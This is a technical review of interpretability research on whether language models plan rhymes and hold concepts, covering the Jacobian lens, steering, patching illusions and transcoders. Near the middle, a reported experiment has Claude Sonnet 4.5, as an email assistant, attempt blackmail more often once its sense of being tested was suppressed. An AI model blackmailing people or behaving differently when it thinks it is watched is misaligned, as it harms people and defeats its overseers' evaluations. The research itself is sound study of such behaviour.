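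Maar and colleagues have partly addressed the problem of words that are split into several tokens. They worried that the words in a rhyme family might share a last token, in which case steering would just swap one token for another. Most of the rhyming words are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, and about half are in Llama's and Qwen's. Even when Gemma2 splits rhyming words, they often don't share a last token. For example, "glare" becomes "g" and "lare", while "flair" becomes "fla" and "ir". The results barely changed when they kept only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model, so it's unlikely that they were steering with tokens. But they controlled for the word that sets the rhyme, whereas the test in the table concerns the word that the model has yet to write.

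The synonym test needs a control, because the model might write "hare" only because the output vectors for "hare" and "rabbit" are similar. Researchers could add the model's output vector for "rabbit" at the newline, at a matched strength. If this produced "hare" as often as the planning feature did, the similarity would explain the result. If the planning feature produced "hare" more often, the case that it represents meaning would be stronger.

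For homophones, the earlier words in the line may reveal more than the last one. A model that plans only the sound of "hare" can write about combs and curls and end with "hair", while one that plans the animal should mention things like fields or dogs before the rhyme. The test therefore also checks for backward planning, without relying on whether a single word appears at the end.

The translation test would be easiest to run on Claude, because Lindsey and colleagues have already moved features for "hot" and "synonym" between languages. The choice of layer would matter because Claude's features are most alike across languages in the middle layers and more specific to one language near the output. A "rabbit" plan could produce "lapin" when researchers add it in a middle layer and "rabbit" when they add it in a later one. That result would fit a model that plans a meaning first and chooses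 the word later, and a test at only one layer would miss it.

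## Does the Jacobian lens find concepts, or words the model might say later?

Of the five definitions of a concept, the one that gives each vocabulary token its own direction changed most in 2026. In July, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it to several Claude models. The lens selects directions by their effect on the tokens a model may write, now or later, but Gurnee and colleagues say these directions identify the concepts the model is reasoning with.

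The difference matters for planning because if "rabbit" ranks high in the lens at a newline, the model may be using the idea of a rabbit to work out the line, or it may only be more likely to write "rabbit" at some later point. The experiments give good evidence that Claude computes with some of the lens's directions, but weaker evidence that each direction is a concept, and they include very little verse.

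### How a small change becomes a direction

To build the lens, Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. For each layer $\ell$, they then took three steps:

1. At each position $t$, they calculated how a tiny change to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ would change the final hidden state at that position and at every later position $t'$. The resulting matrix of partial derivatives is called a Jacobian.
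2. They averaged these matrices over positions and passages. With $L$ for the last layer, the result is $$J_\ell=\underset{\text{passages}}{\text{mean}}\;\;\underset{t'\ge t}{\text{mean}}\;\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$
3. They multiplied $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the matrix that turns a final hidden state into token scores. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one vocabulary token.

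To read a hidden state, they compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

and look at the tokens with the highest scores.

The passages are fixed texts, so all effects on later positions pass through attention. A plan stored at a newline would also have to affect later positions through attention.

The Jacobian for a single passage reflects both the model's general tendency to write a word and that passage's particular use of it. Averaging across passages is meant to leave only the general tendency. Dehaene and Naccache call this step the conceptual heart of the method in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), one of the commentaries Anthropic invited.

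The logit lens, which skips the first two steps, assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the final layer. The tuned lens learns a linear map for each layer to make the readout match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared both with the J-lens on a prompt that Claude answers with "red" after working out "Mars". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed only word fragments in earlier layers before showing "Mars" and "red", and the tuned lens showed "red" almost from the start.

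Another invited reviewer, Neel Nanda (2026), explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* why the tuned lens shows results the model has not yet computed. The tuned lens is a map fitted to predict what a hidden state will lead to, so its predictions include anything later layers will work out from that state. The J-lens instead uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further work. Nanda also notes that a J-lens restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens on Gurnee and colleagues' tests. Most of the full J-lens's improvement over the logit lens came from counting effects on later tokens.

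J-space is the set of hidden states that can be built from a few of these directions. If $v_w$ is the direction for token $w$, a state in J-space has the form

$$\sum_{w\in S}c_w v_w,\qquad c_w\ge 0,\quad |S|\le k,$$

where $S$ is a set of tokens and $k$ is usually at most 25. J-space is not a subspace in the usual sense, because all the directions together typically span the whole residual stream. Picture three arrows in a plane. Any two that aren't parallel can reach every point if we allow negative amounts, but with only one arrow at a time and no negative amounts, we can reach just three rays.

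The J-space part of a hidden state is the point of this form closest to that state, which Gurnee and colleagues approximate with a search algorithm. This part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states. As with sparse features, the list of active tokens isn't unique.

### What a stored push would explain

The lens can only rank words, so it returns words whatever a hidden state contains. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel (2026) describes what the lens measures as "smeared reportability", a tendency to say something, averaged over many contexts. More broadly, Hoel objects to the comparison with consciousness. He argues that if a theory equates consciousness with information that a system can report, and researchers find that information by its effect on reports, no result could count against the theory.

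The same worry applies to the word "concept". A direction chosen because it promotes "spider" will help the model say "spider", and Gurnee and colleagues accept that some link between the lens and what the model says follows from how the lens is built. To show that the direction also represents a concept, an experiment has to find an effect that promoting the word wouldn't have. If the direction only promoted "spider", adding it should make the word more likely and removing it should make the word less likely, but neither change should affect the answer to a question about legs.

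### Naming a concept on request

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. They exchanged the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the hidden states, and the model answered "Rugby". If $V$ contains the two directions and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, the swap is

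$$h'=h+V\left(\sigma(c)-c\right),\qquad c=V^{+}h,$$

where $c$ gives the amounts of the two directions in $h$ and $\sigma$ exchanges them. The rest of the hidden state stays the same.

They repeated this across 14 categories, always swapping in an item that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. To compare J-space with the rest of the hidden state, they also made ordinary concept vectors by recording the hidden state just before Claude answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, built from 16 lens directions, and a remainder. They scaled every change to the same size.

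| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | Not applicable | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | About 93% | 5% |

The changes were the same size, so a weaker change can't explain why the remainder failed. Most of what distinguishes Claude's hidden state for rugby from its states for other topics seems to do little to make Claude name rugby. But this doesn't show whether J-space contains the concept, because the method chose its directions for their effect on writing the word, and the test measured how often the word became likely. The test would rank the two parts the same way if J-space held only a tendency to say the word later.

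The researchers also swapped the remainder while holding the relevant lens directions at their original values, and the swap's effect fell to zero. They conclude that even the 5% depended on J-space. That may be right, but holding the directions fixed also keeps "Soccer" at its usual strength, so it competes with the new item.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its hidden states, and asked what it detected. They wrote the start of the model's reply, which said it had detected something, and added the direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model wrote "lightning" at the point in the reply where it had to name the thought, and not earlier. Across 100 concepts, it named the added one in most trials.

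So the direction doesn't push the model to write a word regardless of context. But it could push the model toward that word only where a word of the right kind fits. Since the reply already claimed a detection, the model only had to supply a noun.

This experiment also shows that a small set of attention heads helps carry such information between positions. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that most faithfully copy lens directions from one position to another. When they switched these heads off, the model named the added concept in 9% of trials instead of 54%. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate.

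### Calculating while copying

More informative cases involve words that the model has no reason to write. In one, Claude was told to work out $3^2-2$ while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Midway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", though neither number is in the sentence. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next token. When the prompt didn't mention the calculation, the lens almost never showed the result.

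Claude seems to have done the calculation while writing something else, but a readout can't show that it used "nine" to reach "seven". The instruction's effect is also smaller than it looks, because in this task and a similar one about categories, the target appeared in the lens readout on most trials even when the prompt only mentioned it, without asking Claude to think about it.

A longer calculation, $(4+17)\times2+7$, allowed a better test. The lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49, each reaching the top rank in a later layer than the last. Gurnee and colleagues then changed the intermediate values using differences between average hidden states, which don't depend on the lens. Changing the first result altered the answer about 71% of the way through the network, and changing the second did so at about 79%, the same depths at which the lens had shown 21 and 42. Nanda considers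 this agreement between methods particularly convincing.

### Swaps that change a different word

Swapping intermediate steps gives the best evidence that a swap does more than make the model likelier to say the swapped-in word, because the model's new answer is a different word. The table shows examples.

| Task | Swap | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" to "ant" | 8 | 6 |
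| Currency before the euro, for the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" to "French" | Peseta | Franc |
| First letter of the number of characters in a line | Forties to sixties | F | S |
| $(4+17)\times2+7$ | "doubled" to "tripled" | 49 | 70 |
| $(4+17)\times2+7$ | 42 to 63 | 49 | 70 |
| $(4+17)\times2+7$ | 21 to 63 | 49 | 133 |

In the last two rows, the researchers inserted the same number, 63, but the model gave different answers. When 63 replaced 42, the model still had to add 7, and when it replaced 21, the model still had to double it and add 7. Making the model more likely to write "63" wouldn't explain either answer.

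Each of 50 test questions had one unstated step, like the spider question. Swapping that step for another made the matching answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" might change the answer only because the "spider" direction already contains some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate step with swapping the answer directly, at different depths. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. If both swaps worked by inserting the answer, they should have taken effect at the same depth.

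The researchers also built probes for the unstated steps without using the lens, then split each probe into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, about as often as swapping the lens directions themselves. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, but only 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed. So the remainder mattered more for reasoning than for naming, although most of its effect still seemed to depend on J-space.

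If the model reasons with "France" as a concept, the same direction should also work across different questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by using the same country swaps on questions about capitals, languages, continents and other facts, with similar tests for months, animals and numbers. Only 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, while swaps between number words never worked at normal strength. The failures mostly involved words that had ranked low in the lens before the swap, so Claude may have represented those items another way.

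### Removing "France" can make the model say it

Another experiment separates the two readings more directly. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that imply something without naming it. For one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, they asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. They then removed the direction for "France" in either the earlier or the later part of the middle layers.

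Removing the France direction in the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if the direction pushes the model towards saying the word. Removing it in the earlier layers left the model able to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. An equally large change along another country's direction had a much smaller effect.

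Removing the earlier direction made "France" more common, which shouldn't have happened if that direction only promoted the word. Avoiding the word seems to have required the information the direction carried. So directions for the same token can carry information in earlier layers and promote the word in later ones. The experiment covered 63 items on one model, but its result is hard to explain if the lens finds only words the model might say later.

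### A name is only part of a concept

Even when Claude computes with a lens direction, that direction may be only a small part of how it represents the concept. After the swap, Claude said that the Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. So Claude's ability to continue in Spanish did not depend on the direction for "Spanish".

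The lens may show no sign of information that a model is using. When Claude wrapped lines of text to a fixed width, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping number directions didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the lens showed numbers, and the same swaps changed the answer. Choosing where to break a line is a simple kind of preparation for later text, so an empty readout at a newline doesn't rule out a plan.

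The lens may be better at finding the name of a property than the property itself. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose in the lens's ranking. A probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely responded to this instruction, though it responded strongly to real Python code. When Claude read a sentence in the past tense, a tense probe responded strongly, but "past" was far down the lens's ranking.

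Lens directions also don't match concepts one for one. After Claude read the single word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". About 25 directions were active at a typical position, but Dehaene and Naccache suspected that reading out tokens inflated this count, since several tokens may describe one object or scene. Later tests with lists of unrelated words support this suspicion. Only about six of the words Claude had read were present at a time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

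Concepts that take several tokens appear in the ordinary lens only in pieces, such as "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". To get a single direction for such a word, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the ends of passages that lead up to it. Swapping the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven one changed Claude's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. Swapping the directions for "tch" and "beeth" could not do this. So Claude must be able to use a composer as an intermediate step even though the ordinary lens has no single direction for him.

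The researchers also trained a pair of auxiliary models to describe Haiku 4.5's hidden states in short phrases, a method they call the oracle lens. At most positions, the phrases looked like predictions of the next few words. At punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries, they were often comments on the situation. Before the last line of a faulty function, one phrase named the error that the code would cause, although the error didn't appear in Haiku's own continuations. So a readout's position in the text may partly determine whether it looks like upcoming words or like an assessment.

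### What the reviewers dispute

Nanda thinks the evidence convincingly shows that models have a working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens is a useful but noisy way to read it. In his example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", models look up "basketball" at "Jordan", before anything in the text shows that the sport will be needed. Many later computations might use that information, so storing it in a consistent direction helps. Some of those computations end with the model writing "basketball", which would explain why a lens based on output words finds a direction that the model also uses for other things.

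On this account the two readings are compatible. The lens finds some of the model's concepts because the model sometimes has to name them.

Hoel is less persuaded and argues that reasoning and generalisation come naturally with reportability. He notes that the logit lens, which measures the link to the output more directly, captures much of the same structure. He also objects to how Gurnee and colleagues divide the network. They treat the last few layers, where the Jacobian lens mostly shows the next token, as output machinery and exclude them from the part they consider a workspace. They admit they drew this boundary somewhat after the fact.

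This is a fair objection to the claim that the middle layers form a distinct workspace. It is a weaker objection to the swap experiments, which don't depend on an exact boundary. A model may not reason with all the information it could report, so swapping "spider" for "ant" tests whether the model uses that information.

Nanda raises a different problem with experiments in which the model writes at length. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that had the chance to blackmail an executive. After researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Removing the directions may have stopped the model from recognizing the test, or it may only have stopped the model from writing those words, and what a model has written affects what it writes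 next. The questions about legs and currencies largely avoid this problem because the model answers them immediately.

### Results on open models

Nanda and two colleagues built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages and repeated many of the tests. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model named, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The tests on translation and misspelled words also succeeded. The arithmetic test failed, and Nanda thinks this may be because the model is less capable or because the replication had mistakes.

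On questions with an unstated step, however, swapping the step seemed to have a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly "France" plus something like "capital city", swapping "France" is close to swapping the answer. The comparison of depths is evidence against this explanation for Claude, but the explanation remains possible for Qwen.

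Hoel cites another analysis of open models, which used Anthropic's code and found no sharp division of the layers into early, middle and late blocks, though he acknowledges that it isn't an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues also found more gradual changes in some Claude models, and say that sampling only some of the layers made the division look sharper than it is.

Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases. After a line such as "the drummer boy marched in line," and a newline, the lens showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean", followed in later layers by "song" or "poem". Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and continue rhymes, although removing them had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary. The tokens may represent an attempt to interpret the line, but they could also be words the model might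 say later, since someone might naturally ask what an obscure sentence means.

### A planned rhyme in the lens

In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, Claude followed "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" as the second line began. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

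Nanda takes this as evidence that the model works back from the rhyme to the word before it. That would be backward planning, but only about as far ahead as choosing "an" before "accountant". The researchers made the swap at every position, including the one just before "coming", so the result doesn't show that Claude had chosen the rhyme at the newline. "Morning light" is also a common phrase, and the "light" direction might promote "morning" directly. Hanna and Ameisen checked for such a direct route by holding other features fixed, and the same check would help here.

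Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lenses on a set of poetry prompts, at a position where the next token was a newline. The J-lens recovered the intended word much more reliably than the logit lens, and the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. But the poetry test failed on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda offers explanations for this, and another possibility is that the model plans its rhymes less than Claude does. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of early planning in Qwen3 models, as did Ma and Rui.

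The lens is also poorly suited to a plan that specifies only a sound. No vocabulary token stands for all words ending in "-ight", so a plan to use that sound would probably appear as a list of words like "light", "night" and "fight", as if each were a separate candidate.

The test with "France" could be adapted to verse. Researchers could ask Claude to finish the soldier couplet without using the most obvious rhyme, then remove the "fight" direction in the earlier middle layers. If Claude then wrote "fight" more often, it must have been using the direction to identify the word to avoid. If it wrote "fight" less often, that would suggest the direction had been making the word more likely.

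## Do interventions reveal a plan or create one?

When Lindsey and colleagues added a "green" feature at the newline, Claude ended its line in "green". This shows that a state at the newline can be sufficient to produce an ending, but Claude had no plan to write "green" until the researchers supplied one. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "habit", which is evidence that Claude's own state was necessary for "rabbit". This second result bears more directly on whether Claude plans without intervention.

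Adding a word at the newline still gives some evidence that Claude normally stores ending words there. If it didn't, it would be strange for later positions to make such good use of an added one, as in the line where "meadow" and "verdant" lead up to "green". So the dispute is largely about whether the added vector affects later positions in the same way as Claude's own plans or changes the line in some cruder way.

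Removing a word can also give misleading results. In their main examples, Ameisen and colleagues suppress a feature by setting it to the negative of its original value instead of zero, so a large effect could exaggerate how much the model relied on the feature.

### Pushing a hidden state outside its normal range

A network learns to process the hidden states that arise in training. Adding a large enough vector to a hidden state can produce one unlike any of these, and what the model then writes may be little evidence of how it normally works.

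We can't compare the strength of interventions across studies by their multipliers alone. Maar and colleagues multiplied their average differences by 1.5, but used multipliers of 400 for a vector made from probe weights and 100 for one made from sparse autoencoder features. An average difference has a natural scale because a multiplier of 1 moves the average state for one rhyme family onto the average for the other. A multiplier of 1.5 overshoots by half that distance. The other two vectors have no natural scale, so researchers have to tune their multipliers.

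| Study | What the researchers changed | Strength | Comparison with normal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Whole hidden state | Replaced with one from another prompt | The model produced the state itself |
| Maar and colleagues | Average difference between rhyme families | 1.5 | Overshoots the new average by half the distance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Features for nouns that follow "a" or "an" | 0 or 5 | Off, or five times the usual value |
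| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme features | −3 for the old rhyme, 7 for the new | No text produces a negative value |
| Lindsey and colleagues | "Synonym" features | 6 | Changed the answer only from about 4 upwards |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Difference between two descriptions | Half the hidden state's length | A large change, after which some lines broke down |

The −3 is stranger than the 7 because the transcoders for Qwen-3 set negative activations to zero, so a feature has a negative value only if a researcher gives it one. Hanna and Ameisen found both numbers by manual search. They also report that steering too hard can force a word into contexts where it doesn't fit, or make the model write only that word.

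Abnormal states don't explain the rhyme changes in open models well, since Maar and colleagues' fairly modest vectors worked about as well as the models' own rhyming, and Ma and Rui's swaps used only states that the model had produced. Abnormal states are a more serious concern for results that appear only when the intervention is strong. They could also hide planning, because a model with a badly distorted state might still produce the new rhyme but lose the ability to prepare for it. This could have contributed to Hanna and Ameisen's negative result on couplets.

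To test whether an intervention reveals a plan or creates one, researchers can increase its strength gradually from zero and note the range of strengths that occurs in ordinary text. If the model has a mechanism for using stored endings, it should respond within that range. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the line.

### A push that works only where the word fits

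The added vector may also raise the probability of "green" throughout the line without making the model prepare for it. Every later position can attend to the newline, so a vector added there can affect every word that follows.

Such a push could easily look like a plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering adds 4 points to the score of "green" at every position. In the middle of the line, "green" starts 9 points behind the leading word, so it still loses. At the end, where an adjective would fit, it starts only 3 points behind, so it wins. The same push therefore produces "green" only at the end of the line, as if the model had planned it.

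Hanna and Ameisen include a good example in their instructions to the model that graded their steered stories. A model steered towards "day" continues "Once upon a time, there was a" with "day when all the day of day day day". They count this as coherent up to the first "day" but not as adaptation, because "day" just replaced "young". Claude's line about a bot who "tried to be helpful and green" could have arisen the same way.

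The position test on Claude is evidence against this explanation. If the "green" feature just made "green" more likely wherever the word fitted, adding the feature a few words before the end should have had some effect, but it had an effect only at the newline. For the choice between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen's frozen-feature test also showed that direct influence explains only part of the effect.

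Researchers could test the explanation on a couplet by feeding the model its original line while steering it, and recording its predictions after each word. A general push should make "green" more likely in the middle of the line, even where it makes little sense. A plan should instead make words that lead to "green" more likely, while "green" stays unlikely until the end. Words like "verdant" might become more likely only because their output vectors resemble that of "green". Adding the output vector for "green" at the same strength would measure this effect.

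### When the model reads its own changed line

A language model generates each word based on the words before it, including its own. If steering changes the second word of a line, that change alone may alter the third, and the whole line can end up different without any plan for its ending.

A single word can strongly affect the words that follow it. Qwen-3 models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun over 80% of the time when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, but even the best models did so only 30% to 40% of the time when given the wrong one. A change in a line's structure under steering is therefore weak evidence that the planned word shaped each part of the line, since one changed word may have altered the rest.

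A plan should also influence the ending through the words that lead up to it. If a representation of "rabbit" at the newline makes Claude write "like a", and "like a" then makes "rabbit" more likely, the model has prepared for its ending. Researchers need to explain why the first word changed and find out whether the newline state keeps influencing the words after that one.

Maar and colleagues have useful evidence on this, because some of their measurements keep the text the same. They had the steered model read the line it had written without steering, and compared its predictions at each token with the original ones. They counted the tokens where the top choice changed, and also those where the Kullback–Leibler divergence was above 1. For two sets of predictions $P$ and $Q$, the divergence is

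$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when they are identical. In the line that began with "Now", steering changed the top choice for the next word, but the divergence stayed below 1 until a comma later in the line. So the early effect was small, and the larger one can't have come from altered words, because there weren't any.

Their couplet about a brick house shows a much stronger effect. After "And stood for years, enduring", Gemma2 9B without steering scored "every", the first word of "every trick", 2.6 points above "sun", the first word of "sun and rain". With steering, "sun" led by 5.48 points. The odds went from about 13 to 1 for "every" to about 240 to 1 for "sun". The newline state must have been influencing the model directly three words before the new rhyme. This is evidence that the model prepared for the rhyme over a short phrase, but it doesn't show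 whether the state had also shaped the start of the line.

Their question about lost keys also showed an effect of steering that the changed verb alone couldn't explain.

### Activating a pathway the model doesn't use

An intervention might work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, even if the change is small, works only at the newline and affects the words between the newline and the target word. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch only part of a hidden state.

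To patch along one direction $v$ of length 1, researchers take the state $h_A$ from another prompt and change the current state $h_B$ to

$$h_B+\left(v^\top h_A-v^\top h_B\right)v.$$

This gives $h_B$ the same amount of $v$ as $h_A$ and leaves the rest of $h_B$ unchanged. Makelov and colleagues describe a direction that combines two unrelated parts. One part differs between the prompts but is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning it could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching either part alone would have no effect. Patching the combined direction changes both parts by an amount set by the difference in the disconnected part, and the change in the dormant part affects the output.

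Their smallest example is a network that returns the number it receives. Given $x$, it computes the hidden state $(x,0,x)$, then outputs $2h_2+h_3$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (0 for every input), and the third carries the number. Suppose the input is 3, so the state is $(3,0,3)$. If we patch from an input of 5 along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the state becomes $(4,1,3)$ and the output is $2\times1+3=5$. The network behaves as if it had received a 5, though the third unit still holds a 3. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores its input in the first two units.

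They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", and the model relies partly on the order in which the names first appeared to predict it. They patched in states from sentences with the names in the opposite order and measured how much this reduced the correct name's lead over the other name, with 100% meaning that the lead was gone on average. They learned one direction inside the MLP block in layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream.

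| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the MLP direction had a substantial effect, but patching the block's entire state slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that provably can't reach the output also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Three attention heads are known to use the information, and for this direction the second check removed the part those heads can't read.

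Misleading directions like this one may be common. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside the MLP block are disconnected, so there are many in which activations could happen to differ between prompts. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They also found similar directions for facts. Changing an MLP block along one of these could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even though changing the block's whole state had almost no effect on the answer.

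They admit that the word "illusion" is contestable, because nobody has a settled definition of a network's true mechanism. The MLP block might contain two meaningful directions that normally cancel out. If so, patching one would reveal an effect that patching the whole block hides. They think this is less likely, partly because effects that cancel almost exactly should be rare. In the toy network, rotating the axes can even make the misleading direction look like the ordinary one.

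Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection is a good reason not to reject an explanation automatically because it meets the definition, but the comparison with whole-state patching is just as informative.

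*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) focuses on that comparison and finds the same mismatch between learned directions and whole states. It also notes that a swap along one direction never moves a state further than replacing the whole state would. A researcher can therefore activate a dormant pathway without making an unusually large change, so checking the size of the change won't reveal this.

Planning results based on average differences seem fairly safe from this problem. Maar and colleagues' vector contains everything that differs on average between two rhyme families, in its natural proportions, so it can't isolate one of two directions that normally cancel. Interventions on single features and swaps of two J-lens directions are more vulnerable. Ma and Rui's results on Gemma-3-27B also give mild cause for concern, because steering the newline produced the new rhyme more often than replacing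 the state at any one layer did. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state, so a larger effect isn't enough to reject a direction.

Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream because everything the model computes at a position has to pass through it. This helps less at a newline, because the second line can get the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line without going through the newline's residual stream.

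### When the transcoder describes the wrong mechanism

Another problem with the evidence from Claude is that the researchers found the route to "rabbit" in a transcoder's imitation of the model. The imitation can match Claude's output on a prompt but compute it differently, which Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues compare the imitation to an approximation of a curve near one point, which becomes less accurate farther from that point. Intervening on the model is like moving away from the point, so it can reveal differences between the imitation and Claude.

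Whether it does depends on how the researchers apply it. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, and simply adding its vector at each one could count its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching instead:

1. They choose a range of layers and record the model's MLP outputs there on the original prompt.
2. They multiply the feature by $M$ and work out how this changes what it writes to each layer. If the feature has activation $a_s$ and writes along $d_s^\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the MLP output $y^\ell$ becomes $$\tilde y^\ell=y^\ell+(M-1)\,a_s\,d_s^\ell.$$
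3. They run the model from the end of the range, so that later MLP blocks respond to the change. Attention patterns keep their original values.

Inside the range, the change can't set off further changes, so its effects on other features there will match the attribution graph however the model works. That match is therefore no evidence for the graph. Beyond the range, the effects can differ from the graph's predictions, because mechanisms the graph missed may overwhelm the predicted effect, or a path the graph shows through several features may not exist in the model.

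Ameisen and colleagues found that their interventions were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The researchers also chose, for each group of features, the range that reduced the output most, so the effects they report are best cases.

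Unfaithfulness casts more doubt on the explanation of the carrot couplet than on the finding itself. Claude itself produced the words, which is why Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the output as their most important validation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed Haiku's ending at the same place without the transcoder. The steps from "rabbit" to comparison features to "like" are less certain because they depend on a route through several features.

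Fixed attention patterns may also affect the position test. If that test held them fixed, a "green" feature could influence the ending only from positions that Claude had already attended to. The newline's special role would then partly reflect which positions Claude normally attends to when it writes the ending. Repeating the test with attention free to change would show whether the feature could also influence the ending from other positions.

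### One experiment on one couplet

No study has combined all of these checks on the same line. Here is one way to do it. Suppose a model finishes the carrot couplet with "rabbit" 60% of the time and "green" 1% of the time. These numbers, and all the others in this example, are invented. The researchers have a direction for each word, taken from a transcoder. They change only the newline, always in the same layers, and draw 500 lines under each condition:

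1. Natural swap: they replace the whole newline state with one from a prompt that the model usually ends in "green".
2. Addition: they add the "green" direction at a half, one, two and four times its normal amount, meaning its average in prompts of that kind.
3. Random change: they add other vectors of the same lengths. Some are purely random. Others are differences between the newline states of unrelated couplets, because a purely random vector may miss everything the model uses.
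4. Ablation: they set the "rabbit" direction to its average value in other couplets, which avoids pushing against the word.
5. Frozen words: they feed the model its original line while adding "green", and record what it would have written after each word.

For the frozen words, researchers need to decide in advance which words lead up to "green". They could count any word that makes an unsteered model at least five times more likely to end the line with "green" when it can't see the first line. They steer the model toward "green" at the lowest strength that makes a fifth of its freely written lines end with that word.

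The table gives the percentages that each explanation might produce. "Unused pathway" means that the model can follow an added plan but doesn't form one on its own.

| Measurement | No change | Plan in use | Abnormal state | General push | Changed text | Unused pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in "green", natural swap | 1 | 40 | 2 | 25 | 20 | 2 |
| Ends in "green", normal amount added | 1 | 35 | 2 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
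| Ends in "green", four times normal | 1 | 65 | 50 | 75 | 35 | 70 |
| Ends in "rabbit", random change as large as four times normal | 60 | 54 | 8 | 55 | 50 | 56 |
| Ends in "rabbit", ablation | 60 | 15 | 58 | 52 | 52 | 58 |
| "Green" predicted mid-line, frozen words | 0 | 1 | 6 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Lead-up words predicted, frozen words | 2 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

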